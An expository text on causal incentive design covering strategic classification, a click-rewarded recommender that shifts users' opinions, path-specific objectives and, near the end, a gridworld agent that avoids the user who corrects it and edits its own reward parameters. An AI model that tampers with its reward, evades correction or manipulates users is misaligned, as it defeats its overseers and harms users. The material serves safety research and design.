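Ashton's dog could change the barometer reading only by pressing a button that had no effect on the pressure. People who want a better score often have several ways to get one, some of which also improve what the score is supposed to measure.

Miller and colleagues describe a software company that filters job applicants with a score based partly on their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and help write. Some applicants realize this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the extra work makes them better engineers. If instead skill leads people to contribute, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, and contributing more does not make an applicant more skilled, just as practising basketball does not make a short person taller.

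Researchers call the study of such responses strategic classification. They usually assume that people best-respond to a score. An applicant with features x, the things the company can measure, chooses the change a that maximizes

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score and c is what the change costs the applicant. A causal model then determines what the change does to the goal. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a score induces as

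I(f) = E[G after everyone responds to f] − E[G].

Each applicant's noise is the same in both terms, so I(f) compares the skill people end up with to the skill the same people would otherwise have had. Miller and colleagues say that the score induces improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming if it is zero or negative. Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even if some applicants get worse. For a single response, improvement means raising the goal, and gaming means raising only the score.

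Miller and colleagues give a counterexample to a common shortcut, which is to classify each feature as either a cause of the goal or a proxy for it. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), many models in this field treat changing a cause as improvement and changing a proxy as gaming. By that rule, if contributions are merely an effect of skill, a score based on them alone should induce only gaming.

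### A score that depends only on an effect of skill

Let X be training, G skill and M open-source contributions, with

X = U_X,  G = X + U_G,  M = G + U_M

and noise terms of variance 1. (Miller and colleagues write this chain as X → Y → Z.) The score is M itself. Applicants can change X by a₁ and M by a₂, but they can't change G directly. The cost is ½aᵀCa, where C is a symmetric two-by-two matrix that makes every change cost something. Written out, it is

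½C₁₁a₁² + C₁₂a₁a₂ + ½C₂₂a₂².

The matrix has determinant 1, which keeps the answer simple. An applicant maximizes a₂ minus this cost, so at the best response

C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0,  C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1.

The solution is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. Each unit of training adds one unit of skill, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

If C₁₂ is negative, the middle term of the cost is negative whenever both changes are positive. Training and contributing together then cost less than the two would cost separately, perhaps because someone who knows a programming language well writes patches faster. Applicants train even though the score doesn't depend on training, because it makes contributions cheaper. If C₁₂ is positive, the two activities compete, perhaps for the same free evenings. Applicants then cut back on training, and the score makes them worse engineers. (Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies incentive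 schemes, has long distinguished complementary from competing tasks.)

For example, let C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5. An applicant who only adds contributions gains at most 0.4 after costs. One who also trains can gain up to 0.5, by raising contributions by 1 and skill by 0.5. If we change C₁₂ to +0.5, the best response still yields 0.5 after costs and raises contributions by 1, so the company sees the same scores, but skill falls by 0.5.

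A causal Goodhart failure can occur even when skill improves. In the original data, an extra unit of M was associated with two-thirds of a unit more skill. When C₁₂ is −0.5, skill rises by only half a unit, so the score induces improvement, but less than the correlation suggested.

### When extra skill raises the score by itself

This calculation counts the whole change in M as the applicant's effort, including any part that extra skill would have produced anyway, because the model treats the change as a hard intervention. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) uses soft interventions instead, so when applicants choose what to do, they can count on extra skill to raise M by itself.

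Their example has the same chain, X → G → M, with

G = X + U_G,  M = αG + U_M

where α is the strength of the effect of skill on contributions. Applicants have a budget of effort, a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1, and spend it to raise M as much as they can. Since M rises by αa₁ + a₂, the best split has a₁ and a₂ in the ratio α to 1, so

a₁ = α/√(1 + α²).

This is also the rise in skill. The best possible rise is 1, when all the effort goes into training. Skill rises by only about 0.10 with α = 0.1, by 0.71 with α = 1, and by 0.995 with α = 10. In all three cases, contributions are downstream of skill and the score depends only on contributions.

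A unit of effort spent on training raises M by α, while a unit spent on M directly raises it by 1. The improvement in skill depends on how these two routes compare, so a company can also increase it by making M harder to raise directly. If α is 0.1 and the limit on effort becomes a₁² + 100a₂² ≤ 1, the rise in skill goes from 0.10 to 0.71. Yan and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters for PhD applicants. The letters are an effect of research ability, and applicants can't easily change them directly, so the most efficient way to get a better letter may be to get better at research.

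The two models seem to contradict each other when C₁₂ = 0. Take α = 1 and a cost of ½(a₁² + a₂²), with no fixed budget. Under hard interventions the improvement is 0, and under soft ones it is 1. The reason is that a₂ has a different meaning in each. In the hard version it is the total change in M, while in the soft version it is only the applicant's own push. If we write t for the total change, the soft version has t = a₁ + a₂, and its cost becomes

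½a₁² + ½(t − a₁)² = a₁² − a₁t + ½t².

This is Miller and colleagues' cost function with C₁₁ = 2, C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = −1. The determinant is 1 and their formula gives an improvement of 1, so the models give the same result once the costs refer to the same changes. In the hard version, C₁₂ = 0 means that training doesn't reduce the cost of a given rise in contributions. This is hard to believe of someone who writes their own contributions, though it might be true of someone who buys them.

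### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Suppose a company has past data on features and skill and knows how hard each change is for applicants. It wants to find a score with I(f) above zero or learn that none exists. Miller and colleagues call this the good incentives problem. They prove that any method that always solves it could also find the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Past data alone generally don't determine those directions, as the three models with identical data on M and G illustrated.

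The theorem assumes we know which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, but not which way the arrows point. The variables must be bounded, and the graph must have no loops and no hidden common causes. For every arrow V → W, there must also be some way of choosing V, given the other variables, that raises the average of W. This last condition holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. It can fail when the noise is multiplied in rather than added. If G = εX and ε averages zero, X affects G, but no choice of X changes the average of G.

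The proof uses the method to orient one arrow at a time. It takes two connected variables, V and W, and treats W as the goal. It considers hypothetical applicants who can change V without effort, but for whom any other change would take more effort than any score could justify. It then uses the method to look for a score that raises W.

- If the arrow runs from V to W, some change in V raises W on average. A score that pays for exactly that change will induce it, so the method must return a score.
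- If the arrow runs from W to V, changing V cannot affect W even indirectly, because a path from V back to W would create a loop. The method must report that no score exists.

The right change may depend on V's starting value, so the proof also gives the method a copy of V that would take applicants too much effort to alter. The method can then orient the whole graph with one query per arrow.

A particular company may still be able to design good incentives. Miller and colleagues describe their theorems as "not hardness results per se". The proof needs a method that works for every invented cost function, while a company faces only the real one. If the company knows that coding courses build skill, it may be able to reward those without knowing the rest of the graph. It could also guess correctly. The theorem rules out a general method for turning past data into good incentives without any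 causal knowledge.

Some work relies on causal knowledge without presenting it as such. Several earlier papers assumed a cost function under which changes that raise a person's qualifications more are also harder to make. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could construct such a function could also work out the causal arrows. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting features into causal and non-causal ones. It assumes instead that the relation between features and outcomes in past data still holds after people change their features. That assumption can be reasonable for coursework or professional training, but it is false for a downstream proxy that people change directly. In the basketball example, it would mean that practice makes people taller.

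### Learning the graph from applicants' responses

The company can also collect new data by changing the score and observing how applicants respond. Yan and colleagues show how to recover the graph from those responses. Their simplest procedure scores one feature per round, such as contributions in the first and test results in the second, and compares the resulting data with data from before any scoring.

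In the basketball example, height was a cause of skill. After everyone practised, players at a given level of skill were shorter on average than before, because practice had also raised their skill. If skill had instead been a cause of height, the average height at each level of skill would have stayed the same. Changing one variable can therefore show whether it causes another or is caused by it. The full procedure applies this test to neighbouring variables while holding their known ancestors fixed, and works down from the top of the graph.

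With n features, this takes n rounds. Each feature must have its own separate cost, and the first small change must be almost free, so that applicants always push the scored feature directly at least a little. A second procedure handles a wider class of costs in at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds, provided that each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. If effects and costs are all linear, some features may never be worth changing, and part of the graph can stay hidden, but 2n rounds are still enough to find the scores that offer the best combinations of accuracy and improvement. A company with ten features would need 10 rounds in the first case, at most 45 in the second and at most 20 in the third.

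These results don't contradict the earlier theorem, because each round is an experiment that supplies causal information missing from past data. However, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores used in intermediate rounds could do badly. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the company learns everyone's outcome after each round, whereas a real company would mostly learn the skill of the people it hired.

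### Accuracy against improvement

A company also wants its score to predict skill. Yan and colleagues prove that one score is best for both purposes if all the features the company can use are ancestors of skill and noise is added to their effects. This score is the average skill given the values of skill's direct causes. The remaining error comes from U_G, the part of skill that is independent of those causes, which no ancestor can help predict.

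Open-source work is a downstream proxy, so it reflects all of an applicant's skill, including talent that no training record would show. Using it makes the score more accurate but also gives applicants a reason to push it directly. Yan and colleagues prove that this can create a conflict, using the chain above with very noisy skill and a very precise proxy. The table uses a version in which X and U_G have variance 10 and U_M has variance 0.0001. All applicants make the same push in this model, so the errors are calculated as if the company subtracts the resulting constant.

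| Score | Mean squared error | Rise in skill that past data suggest | Actual rise in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, X | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Contributions, M/α, with α = 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Contributions, M/α, with α = 10 | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 0.995 |

With α = 10, the company gives up almost nothing by scoring contributions. With α = 0.1, it has to choose between predicting skill accurately and improving it, because a linear score that combines training and contributions and keeps half of the possible improvement has an error of at least 6.6. Accuracy in past data is also a poor guide to what will happen once people respond. With α = 0.1, the proxy predicts skill almost perfectly, but skill rises by only about a hundredth of what one would expect from the old correlation.

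A downstream proxy can also help by showing what to reward. In another of Yan and colleagues' examples, raising X helps some people and harms others:

G = UX,  M = G

where U is 1 for most people and −1 for the rest. Suppose that U is 1 for 60 per cent of them. If the score rewards everyone for raising X by one unit, average G rises by only 0.2, because 40 per cent get worse. But the sign of M reveals who is who. A score that rewards people with positive M for raising X, and people with negative M for lowering it, raises G by 1 for everyone. Nobody can cheat by changing the sign, because M starts at least two units from zero and the effort budget allows a direct push of at most one.

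Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *Causal Strategic Classification* that a predictor can become less accurate when people's true outcomes change, even if they improve. They distinguish two kinds of shift. When people change causes of the outcome, the distribution of those causes changes, but the probability of the outcome given their values stays the same, as long as any unobserved causes are independent of them. When people change features that are merely correlated with the outcome, the relation between features and outcome changes as well.

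*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde et al., 2026) gives conditions under which accuracy and improvement go together. In one example, a bank predicts whether people will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education predicts it only because both depend on social background, which the bank doesn't observe. Suppose that background affects repayment only within a limited range of incomes, and that applicants can manage the effort of moving above that range. The bank can then set its income threshold above the range. Anyone who reaches it will repay, whatever their background, and the bank makes no errors. If chance also affects repayment, some error remains. The expected loss can then grow without limit if the classifier also uses education, but not if it uses only causes, however far people go to pass.

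This doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues' case for downstream proxies, because the graphs are different. In the bank example, education is a confounded proxy. Applicants' background affects both their education and whether they repay, and they can't change that background. They can only raise their education directly, which doesn't affect repayment. A downstream proxy is affected by the goal, so people can also raise it by improving the goal itself.

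### The cheapest route

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) works out which features people will change in a general linear graph. Each feature has a ratio, which is the sum of its effects on the score along every path divided by the cost of changing it. If costs are proportional to effort, it is optimal to put all effort into the feature with the highest ratio. In the hiring chain with equal unit costs, the ratio is α for training and 1 for a direct push. People therefore put all their effort into training if α is above 1 and none if α is below 1, in which case skill doesn't rise. When each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as in Yan and colleagues' example, people divide their effort and shift gradually towards training as α rises.

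Uncertainty also affects the choice. In a special case that Efthymiou and colleagues analyse, people put more effort into features with a larger expected effect on the score, and less into those whose effect is more uncertain. This could make applicants less likely to raise their contribution count by improving the goal. An applicant who isn't sure that a year of study will lead to more contributions has a reason to inflate the count directly.

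Time can work in the other direction, because skills last. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, consider people who can raise a test result either by improving, at a cost of c⁺ per unit, or by cheating, at a lower cost of c⁻. Both raise the result equally, so in a single test nobody improves. In a series of tests with promotion and relegation, some of today's improvement still counts in the next test, while cheating has to start again from nothing. The effective cost of improvement falls to

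(1 − βγ)c⁺

where β is the weight people give to the next period and γ is the share of their skill that they retain. If both are 0.9, this is 0.19c⁺, so improvement can cost about five times as much as cheating and still be worthwhile. If the effective cost exceeds c⁻, no sequence of tests will induce anyone to improve. Even below that limit the thresholds have to be right, since people may still cheat if the bar is very low or very high.

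If people cannot raise the proxy by improving the goal, an institution can only try to correct for gaming. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) models people who alter the information that determines whether they receive a treatment, without changing how much they would benefit from it. If manipulation is equally difficult for everyone, raising the cutoff by a fixed amount gives the treatment to exactly the right people. If the difficulty varies, no single cutoff can do this in general. In one of Bong's examples, one group can inflate its apparent benefit by 0.90 and the other by only 0.35. A cutoff high enough to exclude everyone whom the treatment would harm also excludes people in the second group who would benefit by up to 0.55.

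These predictions assume that people respond roughly as the formulas say. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) tested a variant of this assumption with simulated people who took advice from the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The simulations covered hiring and four other settings, with a thousand people in each. On average, the advice raised scores and qualifications about as much as the theoretical best response, or more, but it spread effort more evenly across features. The hiring simulation treated education and computer skills as causes of being qualified, and previous salary and self-reported years of coding as non-causal. The results support the formula as a rough guide to such advice, but they aren't evidence that scoring applicants makes them more skilled, because the researchers chose these labels and no real applicants took part.

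A downstream proxy is safe to optimize if the easiest way to raise it is to improve the goal. For the software company, this means that becoming a better engineer must be an easier way for applicants to produce more contributions than any other method, such as splitting one patch into ten. If each method gets harder the more an applicant uses it, the comparison applies to each additional contribution, and some gaming will usually remain. The easiest method can also change while every arrow in the causal graph stays the same. If somebody starts selling ready-made contributions at a low price, applicants who would have studied to raise their score may buy contributions instead.

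## A recommender paid in clicks: reading incentives from an influence diagram

An applicant who buys ready-made contributions gets a higher score by a route the company never intended. Causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and utility to a causal graph, can help a designer find such routes before the optimizer does. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them in *Agent Incentives* to work out which variables an agent has a reason to influence.

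One example is a system that recommends posts to the users of a website. The posts shift a user's opinions, the opinions affect what the user clicks on, and the designers reward the system for clicks. Clicks are the proxy M, and the goal G is whatever the designers want for the user. The designers did not ask for a system that changes opinions, but it is easier to get clicks from a user with more predictable tastes.

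### Decisions, utilities and information links

The diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is a variable that the agent sets, here the posts D. A utility node is a quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average, here the clicks M. The rest are chance nodes: the user's original opinions O₀, the system's profile of those opinions, and the opinions O that the user holds after seeing the posts. The arrows are

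O₀ → profile ⇢ D,  O₀ → O,  D → O,  D → M,  O → M.

The dashed arrow is an information link. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows, uses arrows into a decision to represent the information the agent has when it decides. D has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which here is a rule for choosing posts given the profile. With a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work as before.

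Suppose the system can show either a political feed (D = 1) or an apolitical one (D = 0), and let O be the probability that the user clicks on a political post. With invented figures,

O = O₀ + 0.3D

M = O if D = 1, and M = 0.5 if D = 0

where M is the average number of clicks per post. A user who starts with O₀ = 0.4 prefers apolitical posts. But the political feed raises O to 0.7, so it brings in 0.7 clicks per post instead of 0.5, and the system chooses it.

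### Which variables the agent has a reason to move

Everitt and colleagues call such a reason an instrumental control incentive. Write O(d) for the opinions that posts d would produce, M(d, o) for the clicks that posts d would get from a user with opinions o, and d* for the agent's best choice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on O if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative d for which

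E[M(d*, O(d))] ≠ E[M(d*, O(d*))]

given what the agent observed. The right-hand side is what the agent actually gets. On the left, the user sees the same posts but holds the opinions that different posts would have produced. For the user above, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.7, so the recommender has an incentive on opinions.

Under an earlier definition, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from doing so, even if it can't. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, which it has no way to do. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, an introduction to these ideas, gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather over his lawn but can't.

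A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to the utility and passes through X or ends there. The path D → O → M passes through the user's opinions, O, so the diagram admits this incentive on them. No such path passes through the user's earlier opinions, O₀, because the recommender cannot change them.

If no path leads from the decision through X to the utility, the incentive is impossible. Either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so giving X the value it would have had under another decision doesn't change the utility. If there is a path, the diagram "admits" the incentive, which means that some set of equations with those arrows produces it, though the actual equations may not. For example, if apolitical posts get 0.8 clicks each instead of 0.5, the arrows stay the same but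 the apolitical feed becomes the best choice. Clicks on that feed don't depend on the user's taste for politics, so the incentive disappears.

The inequality in the definition also holds in some cases where the agent gains nothing from its influence. If political posts slightly bored a user, lowering O from 0.6 to 0.55, the political feed would still beat the apolitical one at 0.5. The two sides of the inequality would be 0.6 and 0.55, so the recommender would formally have an incentive on opinions, even though it would do better if it didn't affect them. We need the equations as well as the arrows to tell whether an agent benefits from changing a variable.

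### Why the arrows have to be causal

Long before anyone applied influence diagrams to AI, decision analysts used them, often just to organize probabilities. A diagram that only organizes probabilities is not enough to identify this incentive. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams that represent the same situation but imply different incentives.

A similar pair for the recommender adds a survey, S, which asks users for their opinions after they have seen the posts. Let D now be a number measuring how political the feed is, and suppose that

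O = D + U_O,  S = O + U_S

with noise of variance 1. Clicks depend on opinions, and survey answers affect nothing. The survey is a dead end in the graph, so the recommender has no incentive to influence it. The same probabilities also fit

S = D + V_S,  O = ½D + ½S + V_O

if V_S has variance 2 and V_O has variance ½. For every feed, these equations give the same joint distribution of opinions and answers. But the diagram now contains the path D → S → O → M, which admits an incentive on the survey. Someone who believed it would also expect that fixing everyone's answers would halve the feed's effect on opinions, when in reality it would do nothing.

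Even experiments that vary the feed can't distinguish the two diagrams, because both imply the same results for every feed. To tell them apart, one would have to alter the survey answers or know that people form opinions before they report them. Carey and colleagues cite the theorem on good incentives from strategic classification to support the point that incentives can't be inferred without causal assumptions.

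### Paying for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign that removes the incentive to influence the user's opinions. The designers use the profile to predict how many clicks the posts would get from a user who still held the original opinions, and they reward the system for that predicted number. In the diagram, the utility node becomes predicted clicks, with arrows from the posts and the profile. Removing the arrow from O to the utility also removes the path from the posts through opinions to the utility.

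For the user with O₀ = 0.4, the predicted clicks per post are 0.4 for the political feed and 0.5 for the apolitical one. The system therefore chooses the apolitical feed and forgoes the 0.2 clicks per post it could have gained by changing the user's mind.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, changes the scheme's reference point from the user's original opinions to the opinions the user would have after seeing "inert posts", which don't change anyone's preferences. This matters when the user's opinions would have changed anyway. Under the original scheme, a user who becomes interested in politics during an election campaign would keep getting a feed chosen for the tastes they had before.

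Both versions need a prediction about a user who doesn't exist, and that prediction can reintroduce the manipulation. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game that chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when players buy weapons. A sword and an expensive, flashy mace are equally good. A player who loses to an expert with the mace learns how to fight with one, but also starts to overrate maces, which is the manipulation the designers want to discourage. Suppose the designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. The ranking and the skill always change together in the data, so a model can fit the data equally well by attributing mace purchases to either. A model that attributes them to the ranking will predict no extra sales, as intended, but one that attributes them to the skill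 will still predict extra sales and keep recommending opponents with maces.

The criterion holds despite this objection, because it applies to the objective that the designers drew, and the system in the example is optimizing a different one. One reply to the post suggests adding skill to the diagram as a separate node and holding it fixed too. This helps, but a designer who keeps fixing nodes in this way will eventually leave the system with no way to raise purchases.

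A more mundane problem in the same discussion is that a website learns about a user's opinions mostly from clicks the user makes after seeing its recommendations. Training on only one post per user would give clean data on original opinions, but it would discard most of the data and could make the recommendations much worse.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the redesign into a general method. It starts from "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method removes the recommender's incentive to influence those beliefs in any direction, so nobody has to specify which beliefs it should reward.

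An ordinary agent chooses a to maximize E[M(a, O(a))], which includes the effect of its action through opinions. With a path-specific objective, it maximizes

E[M(a, O(ā))]

where ā is a default action. The posts are the ones under consideration, but the opinions are those that the default posts would have produced. The effect of a on the utility along every other path still counts.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long route, because under that assumption the short route stays blocked even if the agent pushes them. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent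 will take the short route, so it adapts to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

To compute the objective, designers need a causal graph, a decision about which variables are delicate, and an estimate of how those variables would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this. The most principled is to simulate a trustworthy default policy, which is roughly what Carey's inert posts do. Designers who can't simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze it at its current value. Everitt and colleagues' redesign freezes the variable, and current-reward-function optimization, a proposal against tampering, applies the same idea to the reward function.

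Designers also need to know how clicks would respond to combinations of posts and opinions that never occur together. Experiments cannot settle this beyond a single time step. Suppose that good posts make a user more loyal, and that loyalty affects later clicks both directly and by changing opinions. The objective should count only the direct effect. This requires predicting how a user would click with the loyalty that the actual posts built, but with the opinions that would have followed from the loyalty built by the default posts. A simulator can give one user two levels of loyalty at once, but an experiment cannot, so designers working outside a simulator have to add assumptions. Carey points to work that uses one such set of assumptions to infer hidden opinions from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour.

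### Influence without an incentive

A second user starts with O₀ = 0.6. The redesigned recommender predicts 0.6 clicks per post for the political feed and 0.5 for the apolitical one, so it chooses the political feed, and the user's taste for politics rises to 0.9. The recommender had no incentive to cause this shift and is not rewarded for it, but the shift still happens because the graph still has an arrow from posts to opinions.

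Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Many recommenders learned in parallel, and the simulation periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. When the researchers scored the recommenders as if users' preferences had developed without the recommenders' influence, preferences still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

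The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no good way to prove stability. They acknowledge that several earlier proposals relied on stability without saying so.

For side effects, Carey defines an impact incentive, which an agent has on X if every optimal policy moves X more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. This can happen whenever the decision affects both X and the utility, even if the graph has no path from X to the utility. Ruling out an impact incentive is therefore a stricter test, and the redesigned recommender fails it because posts affect both opinions and predicted clicks.

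A designer who wants to keep opinions from changing can subtract a penalty of λ for each unit the posts shift them. For the second user, the political feed is then worth 0.6 − 0.3λ, and the recommender switches to the apolitical feed once λ exceeds one third. But the penalty adds an arrow from opinions to the utility, which restores the instrumental control incentive: the agent now has a reason to keep opinions from changing. Carey would reserve such penalties for cases with a clear standard for how the variable should behave, such as a site that wants to resist content creators who push users towards extremism. If the worry is manipulation by the recommender itself, a path-specific objective leaves users free to discover new interests.

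### Longer horizons and different agents

A real recommender makes many decisions, and posts shown this week can shape opinions that bring it clicks next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the criterion to a simple remedy, which is to reward each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive on every later state and reward, but under this scheme the incentives stop at the current step because no later variable lies on a path to the utility.

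This method needs no model of what users would have thought if they had seen other posts, but it needs an overseer with good foresight. The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards, because that would restore the path through later opinions. The agent also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. In the example with two feeds, the method would achieve nothing, because the shift in opinion produces its extra clicks within the same step.

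A harder problem is that the answer can depend on what one draws as the agent, even when the program and its behavior stay the same. Carey's example is Q-learning, the family of algorithms that includes DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated long-run reward. If one draws the whole algorithm as the agent, with reward as its utility, there is a path from its actions through later states of the world to later reward. If one draws only the step that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, which depends only on the present situation and action, so there is no path through anything later.

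Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. A diagram of only the algorithm's last step would have shown no incentive to influence users' opinions. Carey hopes that diagrams with nodes for causal mechanisms will make the choice of agent less arbitrary, but these diagrams also depend on modelling choices.

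The analysis also assumes that the agent maximizes its utility node. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls the analysis descriptive because it derives incentives from a given graph and doesn't measure whether they change behaviour. In Su's experiment with two language models, putting incentives into the wording of the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models completed their tasks, so a diagram with those incentives as the models' utility would have been wrong.

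### The goal as a separate node

Nothing so far shows that the recommender does harm, because the diagram includes the clicks that the designers reward but not the user's interests. We can use an influence diagram to find which variables the agent will change to raise M, and a proxy graph to find whether raising M raises G. We can combine them by adding G to the influence diagram as a chance node. A utility node would describe an agent that already pursues the goal.

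Suppose that each click is worth one unit to the user, and that each unit by which the feed shifts the user's taste costs two:

G = M − 2(O − O₀).

Clicks are now a mediator, and the posts also affect the goal through opinions. The table shows what happens to the two users under each reward scheme.

| User's original taste, O₀ | Recommender's reward | Feed chosen | Clicks, M | Goal, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
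| 0.4 | Actual clicks | Political | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | Clicks predicted from O₀ | Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Actual clicks | Political | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Clicks predicted from O₀ | Political | 0.9 | 0.3 |

For the user who starts at 0.4, rewarding actual clicks raises clicks by 0.2 and lowers the goal by 0.4. The redesign prevents this, but it changes nothing for the user who starts at 0.6, for whom the goal still ends up 0.2 lower than under the apolitical feed.

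The proxy graph shows the harmful side path, but we need the influence diagram to tell whether the recommender will take it. If apolitical posts got 0.8 clicks each, a political feed would still harm the first user, but a recommender rewarded for clicks would have no reason to show it. We also need the proxy graph to judge whether the incentive on opinions in the influence diagram is worrying. In the simulation, recommenders also had an incentive to make users more loyal, which the researchers were happy to leave in place because loyalty came from good service. Without the arrow from opinions to the goal, we would also miss the harm to the user at 0.6 under the redesign.

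Drawing G also raises the question of whether a click has any value to the user. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers users who spend a lot of time on content with little long-term value, which signals to the algorithm that they want more of it. For these users, original opinions are a doubtful standard, because a recommender that serves them faithfully will keep reinforcing habits the users would rather break.

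Shirali's users can also act strategically, choosing what to engage with to steer the algorithm. An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent this, because it models one agent's decisions and treats everyone else as part of the environment. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes the multi-agent version, in which each participant has their own decisions and utilities. The user's utility node need not match the designers' G, particularly if the designers work for an advertiser.

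Choosing what goes into G is partly a question about values, but causal structure constrains the answer. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure that starts from a causal graph containing everything relevant to value. The procedure adds a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows to that node from the variable and its direct effects. A variable that matters only through its consequences gets no value node. If a shift in political taste is bad only because the user loses friends over it, the value node belongs with the friendships. A designer who leaves friendships out of G and penalizes shifts in political taste instead is using another proxy.

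## Rocks and diamonds: tampering with the reward channel

The recommender could change its users' opinions, but it couldn't change how the website counted clicks. Other agents might be able to change how their reward is computed, because the program that computes it runs on a computer in the world they act in. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with this computation, and how to design agents that have no such reason.

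An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. It can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, either by rewriting it or by interfering with the people who update it. Or it can leave the program alone and feed it false information. Rats have done something like the first. In experiments in the 1950s, researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that switched on the current so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

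### A gridworld with an editable reward function

In the paper's main example, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want it to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At every step its reward is

M = θ_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_R × (rocks in the goal area)

where each θ is either 1 or −1. The intended values are θ_D = 1 and θ_R = −1, but the agent starts with the opposite ones, so at first it gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

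Two squares of the grid represent the two parameters, and the agent flips the sign of a parameter by stepping on its square. A user stands on another square and sets both parameters to the intended values when the agent steps there. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter squares. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking such an assumption.

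The goal G is the reward under the intended values, which is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. To compare plans, suppose the goal area has room for all three and the episode is long enough that walking time does not matter. The best plan is then the one with the highest reward per step once everything is in place.

Write S for the positions of everything on the grid, Θ for the two parameters and A for the agent's action. Two kinds of path lead from an action to the reward:

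A₁ → S₂ → M₂,  A₁ → Θ₂ → M₂.

The agent can affect the reward along two paths. One runs through the world, where the agent pushes things around. The other runs through the parameters Θ. G depends on the positions and the intended values, so changing Θ can raise the reward while G stays the same, much as leaked questions raised mock marks. Because of this second path, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the parameters.

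A standard agent, which maximizes the reward it actually receives, has this incentive. If it gathers the two rocks under the original parameters, it gets 2 per step. If it lets the user correct the parameters and then gathers the diamond, it gets 1. If it avoids the user, steps once on the diamond parameter and gathers everything, it gets 3, so it does this, and G is then −1.

We can't tell from the agent's movements alone that this is tampering. The same plan would be good play in a game where some squares changed the scoring rules. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that one can identify tampering only after deciding which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the designers assumed about it.

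### Judging the future by the current reward function

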